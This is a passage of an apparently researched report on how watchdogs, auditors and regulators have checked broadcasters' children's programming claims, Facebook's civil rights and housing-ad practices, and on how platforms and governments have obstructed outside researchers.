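Stations now had to tell the FCC which of their programmes served children's educational needs, and the public could read their reports. The Center for Media Education, an advocacy group in Washington, reviewed them a year after the law took effect. It found that few commercial stations had added educational programmes, and that some were counting the cartoon *The Jetsons* and repeats of the 1950s comedy *Leave It to Beaver* as educational (Walsh, 1992, *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare*). According to FAIR, a media watchdog, a Tennessee station said that *The Jetsons* "instructs children about the world in the year 2000". Senator Joseph Lieberman found that a Cincinnati station had included in its list a talk show about parents who let their teenagers have sex at home.

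This kind of check takes few resources and is hard to rebut. The station wrote the label itself, so it could hardly claim that its critics had misrepresented it, and most newspaper readers had seen *The Jetsons* and could judge the label for themselves. The group did not have to prove that the programme harmed anyone. Groups that test AI companies' child-safety promises use the same method. Its weakness is that groups naturally publicise the silliest examples, which do not show how common the problem is.

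In *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, Kunkel and Canepa studied the problem more systematically by examining 48 stations that applied for renewal in 1992. The stations claimed to air an average of about three and a half hours a week of educational programmes made for children, but many of these programmes were of doubtful educational value. Many stations had also filled in their applications incorrectly or fallen short of their obligations.

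The FCC responded within months. In March 1993 it suggested a sample guideline of at least one hour of educational programmes during the week and another at the weekend (Education Week, 1993). The National Association of Broadcasters objected that Congress had clearly rejected quotas, and had also said that stations were unsure what counted as "educational". The law was vague, so that second complaint was fair, but the vagueness hardly explains counting the talk show as educational.

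By 1995 the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, wanted three hours of educational children's programmes a week. The Center for Media Education asked for an hour a day, in a filing joined by the National PTA (the main parent-teacher organisation) and the elementary school principals' association, according to Education Week (1995). In 1996 the FCC settled on three hours a week. To count, a programme had to have education as "a significant purpose", last at least half an hour, and run every week between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.

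Three hours was less than the stations in Kunkel and Canepa's sample had already claimed to air in 1992, and broadcasters said they were exceeding it. The definition of educational programming therefore mattered more than the number of hours. A cartoon could easily meet the conditions on length and schedule, and the FCC still largely left stations to certify that their programmes were educational.

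Researchers kept finding weak programmes under the new rule. In 1999 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania judged that a fifth of the programmes that stations presented as educational had "little or no educational value". Most had some, which was probably an improvement on 1992, although nobody had scored the earlier programmes the same way. In 2004 the advocacy group Free Press repeated the simpler check in *Television stations betray educational programming obligations* and found stations reporting *Jackie Chan Adventures* as a core educational programme.

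### The Univision penalty

In August 2005 the United Church of Christ, which had won standing for audiences in the WLBT case, filed a petition to deny against WQHS-TV, a Cleveland station owned by the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. The station had told the FCC that *Complices al Rescate*, a soap opera starring 11-year-old twin girls, was educational. The church hired an expert on Latinos in the media, who found that any educational content was "at best" incidental, as Education Week reported in *Federal File* (2007). The church's lawyer, Angela Campbell, said the programme was aimed at adults. The church and the National Hispanic Media Coalition also challenged Univision's San Francisco station, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves Transfer Of Univision*.

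The claim that a soap opera was educational was less obviously absurd than the same claim about *The Jetsons*, and many officials and reporters could not follow the soap opera in Spanish, so the expert's opinion mattered more than it had in 1992. Like Banzhaf, the groups had a published rule, an undisputed record of what the station had aired, and a regulator with the power to act. The Center for Media Education also had a record of what stations had aired in 1992, but the law was then so vague that a station could defend labeling almost any program educational.

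The groups were also lucky with the timing, because a planned sale gave Univision a strong reason to settle quickly. Its owners had agreed to sell the company to private investors for $12.3 billion, and the FCC generally could not transfer licences while complaints against the stations were pending. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million, a record for the FCC. The settlement covered complaints about 24 stations over 116 weeks and set conditions on the company for two years, as Next TV reported in *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint*. Local challenges had thus produced a company-wide penalty, but it was only about 0.2% of the sale price.

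The penalty did not solve the wider problem. A 2008 content study by the advocacy group Children Now found that only one in eight educational programmes met the group's standard, according to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*. This does not show a decline from Annenberg's result, because Annenberg had counted the programmes with almost no value, while Children Now counted the good ones. Together, the two figures suggest that stations had learned to avoid the most ridiculous labels but were not making many excellent programmes. In 2019 the FCC loosened the guideline and let stations move some of the three hours to secondary digital channels.

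The limits on advertising have been easier to enforce. In 2025 Univision agreed to pay another $300,000, this time because 41 stations had shown too many commercials during *Pokémon*. No watchdog group had to find the violations, because the company had disclosed them in its own renewal applications, as TV Technology reported in *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*. Minutes of advertising can be counted, so a broadcaster has little room to dispute the total, but it can nearly always argue that a cartoon is educational.

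## Facebook's civil rights audit and the housing advertising cases

Facebook has no licence to renew, so its American critics could not petition a regulator to shut it down. They could sue the company or persuade it to agree to an audit. From 2018 civil rights groups did both, over some of the same complaints, so the voluntary audit can be compared with lawsuits that could force Facebook to act.

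### Advertisements that excluded Black house-hunters

In October 2016 Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., reporters at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. They used Facebook's menus to exclude users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity", a label that Facebook assigned based on what users did on the site. Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that show a racial preference. The reporters could print a screenshot of the menu as evidence.

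In February 2017 Facebook announced a system to catch discriminatory advertisements. That November ProPublica ran a second test, submitting dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved all of them. The second test was arguably more damaging than the first, because it showed that the new system didn't work.

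In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local housing groups sued Facebook in a federal court in New York. They had created a fictitious real estate agency and found that Facebook would let it hide advertisements from women or from families with children. The groups could establish standing more easily than WLBT's viewers had, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1982 that a fair housing group could sue over discrimination that drained its resources. Facebook argued that it was protected by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the housing groups.

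Facebook settled this case and several others in March 2019, before the court ruled on that defence, and paid just under $5 million in all. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or zip code. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) confirms that Facebook also opened a public library of housing advertisements and made every advertiser certify that it would not discriminate. The plaintiffs won the right to test the advertising system themselves, whereas challengers who settled with broadcasters in the 1970s seldom had any good way to check that a station was keeping its promises.

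These terms covered only the audience that an advertiser chose, not the next step, in which Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees the advertisement. The software runs an automatic auction that depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on a prediction of how likely the user is to respond. If it predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for sawmill jobs, it will show the advertisement mostly to men, even when the employer wanted to reach everyone.

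In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies. Because the targeting was the same each time, the differences had to come from the content of the advertisements and how Facebook delivered them.

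### How the groups got an audit

Facebook agreed to a civil rights audit in May 2018, two months after the housing groups sued. Civil rights organisations and some members of Congress had pressed for one. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that the company had "accepted the call". Facebook paid for the audit and hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, who worked with Megan Cacace and other lawyers from the civil rights firm Relman Colfax.

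Murphy writes that at first Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and its top managers were not actively involved. Pressure from the groups changed both. The racial justice group Color Of Change (2018) said it had pushed for the first public report, but headlined its response "Do Better".

That first report, which Facebook released in December 2018, mostly set out the scope of the work after interviews with more than 90 organisations. It also listed some early changes, including a broader ban on voter suppression. According to Mother Jones' *Facebook Just Released Its New Plan for Protecting Your Civil Rights* (2019), the report gave few specifics and left advocates unimpressed.

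The second report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2019), described more progress than the first. Facebook had banned praise of white nationalism and white separatism, which it had previously treated as different from white supremacy. It had promised rules against interference with the 2020 census and set up a task force of senior executives led by Sandberg. The auditors had also examined why moderators kept deleting posts that condemned hate speech, which was a frequent complaint, and Facebook was testing changes to its review tools and to how its moderators specialised.

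The report also listed the March 2019 advertising settlement among the commitments Facebook had made "as a result of this audit". The audit may have helped, but the lawsuits Facebook faced at the time are enough to explain the settlement.

### What the auditors saw and what Facebook refused

The auditors had much better access to Facebook than any outside group. The company assigned three staff to work with them full time and more than 15 others part time, and the auditors could raise problems while Facebook was still writing a policy. But the audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, leaving out Instagram and WhatsApp. The auditors did not get full details of Facebook's trials of tools for finding bias in its algorithms, so they could not judge whether the tools worked. They also ran out of time to examine harassment and privacy properly.

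The auditors mostly had to rely on Facebook's own figures. Facebook reported, for example, that of the hate speech it removed, its software had found 89% before any user complained, up from 65% a year earlier. This figure does not measure how much hate speech stayed up. The auditors made the same objection to Facebook's statistics on voting posts. They also asked Facebook to start recording which groups hate speech was aimed at.

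Facebook accepted many of the detailed recommendations. It removed a vague exception for humour from its hate speech rules, extended those rules to attacks on people from a region, such as Central America, and banned posts that called on others to harass someone. It introduced census rules that also applied to politicians, and agreed to hire a vice president for civil rights.

Facebook would not extend its ban on white nationalism to posts that promoted the ideology without using the words "white nationalism" or "white separatism". It also would not routinely send users' reports of voter interference to human reviewers, because it had found in 2018 that most such reports concerned ordinary political opinions. It agreed to add civil rights questions to some reviews of new products, but all but one were voluntary. The auditors wanted mandatory reviews that could stop a launch.

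Both auditors agreed to go on advising Facebook after the audit, and Relman Colfax was helping to write its staff training. Facebook's money could have made them reluctant to criticize the company, but it does not seem to have done so. The final report is hard on Facebook and calls some of its decisions "devastating". The auditors' bigger problem was that Facebook was free to disagree with them.

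### Political speech and voting

Facebook and the auditors disagreed most seriously about politicians' posts. In September 2019 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, said that the company exempted these posts from fact-checking and would generally treat them as newsworthy even when they broke its rules. The auditors thought this gave powerful people more freedom to mislead voters than ordinary users had. The exemption from fact-checking was much broader than the newsworthiness exception, which Facebook told the auditors it had used for politicians only 15 times worldwide in the past year, including once in the United States.

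In May 2020 President Trump posted that ballots in Nevada and ballot applications in Michigan were illegal, though both states had issued them lawfully. He also wrote that California was sending ballots to "anyone living in the state", though voters had to register first. Facebook's rules prohibited false statements about how to vote. The company decided that the first two posts accused officials of breaking the law, which its rules allowed, and that the phrase in the third might be shorthand for registered voters.

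Murphy, Cacace and a voting expert whom Facebook had hired all thought the three posts plainly broke the rules. The two auditors also objected when Facebook left up Trump's warning during the George Floyd protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", which the company classed as a statement about government action. In each case the auditors spoke to the decision-makers only after the decision had been made.

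Facebook had a reasonable argument about Michigan and Nevada, since politicians often accuse officials of acting unlawfully and a company is badly placed to settle such disputes. Its reading of the California post is harder to defend, because someone who believed the post might not register to vote. Either way, Facebook could resist the auditors' request to remove a president's posts in an election year much more easily than a request to redesign an advertising menu.

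### The advertising boycott of July 2020

Some of the groups that had asked for the audit then put pressure on Facebook through its advertisers. In June 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color Of Change, Free Press, Common Sense Media, the campaign group Sleeping Giants and others launched Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever, Coca-Cola, Starbucks, Ford and Verizon. Some paused their advertising for longer or on other platforms too.

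The campaign's ten demands included a top executive with civil rights expertise, regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, refunds for advertisers whose ads had appeared beside content that Facebook later removed, and an end to Facebook recommending hateful groups.

On 26 June, the day Unilever said it would withdraw its advertising, Facebook's shares fell by about 8%. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced labels for posts about voting and tighter rules on advertisements that attacked immigrants. Facebook had promised to review its voting policies three weeks earlier, after protests by its own staff, so the boycott was probably only part of the reason for the changes. In July, Facebook confirmed that it would hire the civil rights vice president, a less senior post than the campaign wanted. The organisers met Zuckerberg and Sandberg that month and were dissatisfied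 with the meeting.

The boycott had little visible effect on Facebook's revenue, which was about $21.5 billion between July and September, 22% more than a year earlier. The company had more than nine million advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. The pandemic had also pushed small businesses to sell online, which may have offset some loss from the boycott, but any loss was too small to threaten the company. A local television station would have suffered much more from losing its main advertisers.

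Facebook banned blackface in August and Holocaust denial that autumn, a ban the Anti-Defamation League had sought for years. The boycott may have hastened both bans, although Zuckerberg gave rising antisemitism as the reason for banning Holocaust denial.

### Court-supervised targets for housing advertisements

In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, had charged Facebook with discriminating both through its targeting tools and in choosing who saw housing advertisements. In their final report, the auditors could say only that the charge was pending and that Facebook was consulting experts, though they thought the company lacked urgency.

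The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, and settled with it in June 2022. The department's summary of the case lists a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. The company also had to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements. Facebook had introduced it after the 2019 settlement to replace a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's customers, but researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn had reported that the new tool could still produce biased audiences.

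The most important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System and meet numerical targets with it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Meta first estimates what share of an ad's impressions each group should receive, based on how many ads of any kind the people eligible to see it were shown in the previous 30 days. As the ad runs, Meta compares the actual shares with these estimates and raises or lowers the advertiser's auction bids to bring the actual shares closer to the estimates.

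The gap between them, known as variance under the settlement, is half the sum of the differences for each group. Suppose men and women should each receive 50% of the showings, but men receive 40% and women 60%. Each group differs by 10 percentage points, so the variance is half of 20, or 10%, which is the share of showings that would have to move from women to men. Users report their own gender, while Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

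The targets set the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay within a 10% variance and the percentage that must stay within a 5% variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met all eight targets for May to August 2024.

| Variance measured | Limit | Target, 300 or more showings | Result | Target, over 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
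| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, is less independent than its title of "independent third-party Reviewer" suggests. Meta proposed it and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta calculated the percentages correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse also built artificial data to test Meta's method and found no weakness large enough to change its verdict.

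### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues carried out the missing check using only the access any advertiser has. They ran pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for products such as hair care and golf instead. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20.

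In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's own baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that the system had adjusted. That makes the adjusted advertisements look closer to the baseline than they otherwise might. Still, the system had a clear effect on one hair product advertisement, whose audience went from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black in all three repetitions.

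With the system on, advertisements reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12% more. In some comparisons, the gap narrowed because both groups saw the advertisement less. Civil rights groups did not want this for housing, where the aim is to let more people hear about a home.

Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement's terms. Meta must balance how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. A small advertisement also counts as much as a large one. Using about 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in, they calculated that Meta could meet an 81% target while leaving out the largest campaigns, which accounted for 79% of all showings. They did not find that Meta was doing this. Guidehouse could check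 by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that met the limits with the sizes of those that didn't.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements but published no targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement instead of a housing one, its audience remained 55–60% Black, close to the result without the system. They tested only one product this way, but the comparison is unusually direct because Meta said it was using the same system in each case. The system worked much better for housing, where a court order set the targets.

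### Which promises lasted

Facebook hired Roy Austin Jr., a civil rights lawyer, as its vice president for civil rights in January 2021. The company later dropped other measures that the auditors had praised. In 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products. The auditors had hoped the team would catch civil rights problems. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool it had given voting rights groups to track false claims.

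The largest reversal came in January 2025, when Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and rewrote its hate speech rules. Ending fact-checking extended to all US users the exemption for politicians that the auditors had opposed. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) shows that the new rules expressly allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. According to CNN (2025), Meta also dropped a ban on saying that protected groups do not or should not exist, and allowed arguments for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender.

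A few days later Meta said it would end its supplier diversity programme and had dropped its targets for hiring women and minorities. During the audit Facebook had promised to spend $1 billion a year with diverse suppliers and to increase the number of people of colour in leadership by 30% within five years. Lambda Legal (2025), an LGBT rights group, accused Meta of "wholly abandoning its commitment to inclusion".

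Rhode Island PBS's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites 'Recent Elections'* reports that slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned. The Independent adds that Meta's public rules only summarise the longer ones that moderators use, so a deleted sentence does not always mean that the company now allows the conduct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas. This projection does not measure how much more hate speech users saw.

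Meta argued that it had been removing too much legitimate speech. The auditors had found such errors, particularly the removal of posts condemning racism, but letting users call gay people mentally ill does nothing to correct those errors. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effect on human rights.

Meta could do all this without anyone's permission because the audit had imposed no legal duties on it. It could not drop the housing targets so easily while the court supervised them, but that supervision was due to end in June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's advertisements, but unless the parties extended the supervision, Meta no longer has to meet the numerical targets or pay an outside reviewer to check them.

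### Airbnb and the AI developers

A voluntary review can produce a useful measurement, as Airbnb's did. In 2016 the company hired Murphy to review discrimination on its home-rental site, after Harvard researchers found that hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Airbnb later worked with Color Of Change on a way to measure the problem. An outside contractor judged what race users would appear to be from their names and photographs, and Airbnb then compared how often each group's booking attempts succeeded.

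In 2021 the success rate on Airbnb was 94.1% for guests who appeared to be white and 91.4% for those who appeared to be Black. Attempts by guests who appeared to be Black therefore failed nearly one and a half times as often, although the gap in success rates was only 2.7 percentage points. Facebook's audit produced no comparable figure for any Facebook product. Airbnb calculates the gap from its own records, though, so outsiders still have to trust the company's calculation or send their own test requests.

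Among AI developers, Google published a civil rights audit by the law firm WilmerHale in 2023, and Meta's audit briefly covered its algorithms. Both audits dealt with large online platforms, not chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a civil rights audit, although outside organisations have reviewed parts of their safety practices.

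## How platforms and governments have obstructed outside monitors

Laura Murphy and Megan Cacace had inside access to Facebook because the company had hired them, but most outside monitors work without a company's invitation. They use the data a platform offers or collect their own against its wishes, and a company that dislikes the findings can cut off the data or sue. Since 2025 the US government has also investigated two American monitors and tried to deport the head of a third.

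### Closing the data sources

In 2018 Facebook opened a public archive of political advertisements, but the archive did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, built a browser extension called Ad Observer to find out. The extension sent them copies of the advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers, with Facebook's explanation of why each person was seeing them. The researchers put the results in a public database, the NYU Ad Observatory. Because the copies came from users' screens, the researchers could also find political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label.

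Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented. According to the researchers, those people were advertisers. Facebook had some reason to be nervous, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal had begun with an academic's quiz app. It also linked the bans to its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC, but within days an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required the bans.

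The dispute led researchers to found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022. The coalition now has about 500 members in 47 countries, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the coalition's own case against the government.

Facebook also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed in near real time which public posts were drawing the most likes, comments and shares. The company gave it free to newsrooms, researchers and groups that tracked election rumours. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators usually dominated. Facebook objected that a post can provoke many comments without reaching many people. This was true, but only Facebook had the figures on reach, and it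 did not publish them at the time.

Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, improves on CrowdTangle by showing how many times people viewed a post, but fewer people can check the data. University and non-profit researchers can apply for access, but most commercial newsrooms cannot, and users have to do much of their analysis inside a closed system.

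Twitter had been more generous than Facebook, letting approved academics download up to ten million posts a month free. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, later renamed it X, and ended free access in 2023. The cheapest package large enough to replace the academic one reportedly cost $42,000 a month. Musk complained that AI developers were taking posts in bulk to train their models. That was a fair commercial complaint, but the company made no real allowance for researchers in its new prices. Researchers surveyed by the coalition that year had cancelled, paused or changed about a hundred studies. X's terms also forbid scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Since November 2024 they have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts collected in a day in breach of the rules.

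### Europe's right of access

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data through two routes.

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts that any user could see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, and they must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections or children. Non-profit groups can qualify, so most watchdogs would use this route.

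Non-public data is harder to get. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit whose main aim is research, and must promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters there. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator rules on that objection within another 15 days.

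Under this procedure, a regulator rather than the platform decides whether researchers qualify, but the process is slow. A group that wanted non-public data before an election might have to apply five months ahead. Researchers could not apply until 29 October 2025, almost three years after the Act came into force, because the European Commission first had to write the detailed rules.

Platforms have made even public data hard to obtain. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting access so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. Earlier that year, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data on the upcoming German election. X contested the order, and the dispute continued well after the election.

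In its first penalty under the Act, the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches. In one, X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and its application process put needless obstacles in their way. The other two concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

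### X's lawsuits against its critics

A researcher who keeps collecting data after a platform closes its official interface will probably break the platform's terms of service. X used its terms against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that has since also tested chatbots. The group had reported a rise in antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts after Elon Musk took over the platform. X sued in July 2023, alleging that the CCDH had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, accessed data improperly and used posts selectively, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

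CCDH had scraped some posts from X's public pages. It had searched others through Brandwatch, a commercial service with licensed access to X's data, using the login of another non-profit, the European Climate Foundation. X said this broke its contracts and a federal law against computer hacking. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH's reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* in March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Defamatory reports would be a different matter, he added, but "X Corp. has carefully avoided saying that they are" (quoted by YubaNet, a Californian news site). X wanted compensation for the loss of advertisers, who had left because of what CCDH published rather than how it had collected the posts.

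The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal judge dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers* treats the ruling as important protection for research that relies on scraping. The institute, which had filed a brief supporting CCDH, slightly overstates that protection. Breyer rejected X's attempt to recover the cost of bad publicity, but he did not give researchers a general right to scrape, and a platform that could show direct damage from scraping might have a stronger case. X's appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*.

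X's case against Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the American media, has lasted much longer. In November 2023, according to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*, the group reported that X was placing advertisements for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers left. Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas within days.

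X and Media Matters disagree more about method than about facts. According to X, Media Matters used an account that followed only 30 others, all extremists or big brands, and kept refreshing the page until the brands' advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. X said that it had shown 5.5 billion advertisements that day, fewer than 50 of them beside the posts in the article, and that only Media Matters had seen some of the pairings.

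X's own figures show that the pairings happened. X's chief executive had recently assured advertisers that the site protected them from this, so a single example was enough to prove her wrong. But the test could not show how often ordinary users saw such pairings, and readers could easily have taken the screenshots as typical. X's rebuttal has a similar weakness, because it counted only the posts in the article, not all the extremist posts on the site. Media Matters could have avoided much of the argument by publishing how many times it had refreshed the page and how many advertisements it had seen in total. Groups that test chatbots must likewise choose whether to publish the number of attempts along with an alarming reply.

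In its Texas case against Media Matters, X did allege falsehood, which may be one reason the case survived when the one against CCDH did not. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss it in August 2024. Robertson, a reporter at The Verge, pointed out that the judge had a financial interest in Musk's success and that the litigation had already caused layoffs at Media Matters. The group has tried to move the case to California. In July 2025 an appeals court said the Texas court had not analysed that request properly and told it to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025)). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when the judge ordered the group to hand over information about its editorial process (Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026)).

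X's subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A judge in California blocked those suits, but in December 2025 an appeals court lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. The group said it had by then spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). No court had yet decided whether Media Matters' article was false.

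X has had less success against advertisers. It sued the World Federation of Advertisers, Nestlé, Shell and others, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott. In March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas threw the case out because X had not shown the kind of harm that competition law covers, even if it had lost revenue (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). X still got part of what it wanted, because the federation had closed its Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which helped advertisers avoid harmful content, within days of the lawsuit in 2024.

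### OpenAI's subpoenas

The AI developer OpenAI has used a milder version of the same pressure. Musk, one of its founders, sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) in 2025 to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plans. They included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which all campaign on AI safety.

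OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode's brief supporting Musk's side raised fair questions about who was behind the group. It was reasonable to ask about Musk's role at the Future of Life Institute, to which he had given $10 million in 2015, but it made less sense to ask the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

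The subpoenas also covered much more than Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode was sponsoring. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his group because of the subpoena. OpenAI may not have intended that result, but a very small organisation can hardly publish criticism of large companies without insurance.

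### The Federal Trade Commission and the advertising agencies

The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations of Media Matters soon after X sued it. Federal judges in Washington blocked both investigations as probable retaliation for the group's speech, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In May 2025, the FTC, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, demanded records of the group's newsgathering, editorial decisions and finances, saying it was investigating advertising boycotts. The case that the ACLU describes began after this demand, and the ACLU supported Media Matters in it.

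Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus", as quoted by Media Matters. An appeals court refused to suspend her order that October and heard the FTC's full appeal on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had "resolved the issues related to Media Matters", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a ruling against it.

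The two sides settled the case in May. The FTC confirmed that Media Matters was not currently under investigation, and each side paid its own costs (Mondaq, *FTC settles with watchdog journalism non profit Media Matters for America*, 2026). Media Matters had to pay its lawyers despite having won at every stage, and the appeals court never issued a ruling that other groups could rely on.

The FTC had more success against NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and sells the ratings to advertisers and other customers. It had sent NewsGuard a broad demand for records too. It also used a merger against the company when the FTC (2025) let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion on condition that Omnicom would not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless a client expressly asked it to.

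In its February *Complaint* (2026), NewsGuard calls the condition a blacklist and accuses the FTC of trying to "burden and bleed" the company. It quotes a speech in which Ferguson described his agency's "tremendous array of investigative tools". According to Foretek's *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (2026), the FTC replied that NewsGuard had misrepresented the speech and could not show retaliation.

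On 15 April the FTC and eight states sued three more large agencies, Dentsu, WPP's media arm and Publicis, and by the next day the FTC had told a court that they had settled. It argued that competing agencies had agreed on a minimum standard for websites and had deprived those below it of money. Ferguson said this had "distorted the marketplace of ideas". The theory is not frivolous, because rivals can break competition law by agreeing not to deal with someone. But because the agencies settled, the FTC never had to prove it. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told The Verge Today (2026) his company did not even work with the agencies that settled.

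The settlements stop the agencies from considering whether a publication follows "journalistic standards", according to MediaPost, which is what NewsGuard rates. The FTC then dropped its investigation of NewsGuard, saying it was no longer necessary. NewsGuard said this made things worse, because the FTC had already stopped agencies from buying its ratings. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue an injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. A group can directly challenge a demand for its records, as Media Matters did, but it is much harder for it to undo a promise that somebody else has made to the government.

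### Visas and deportation

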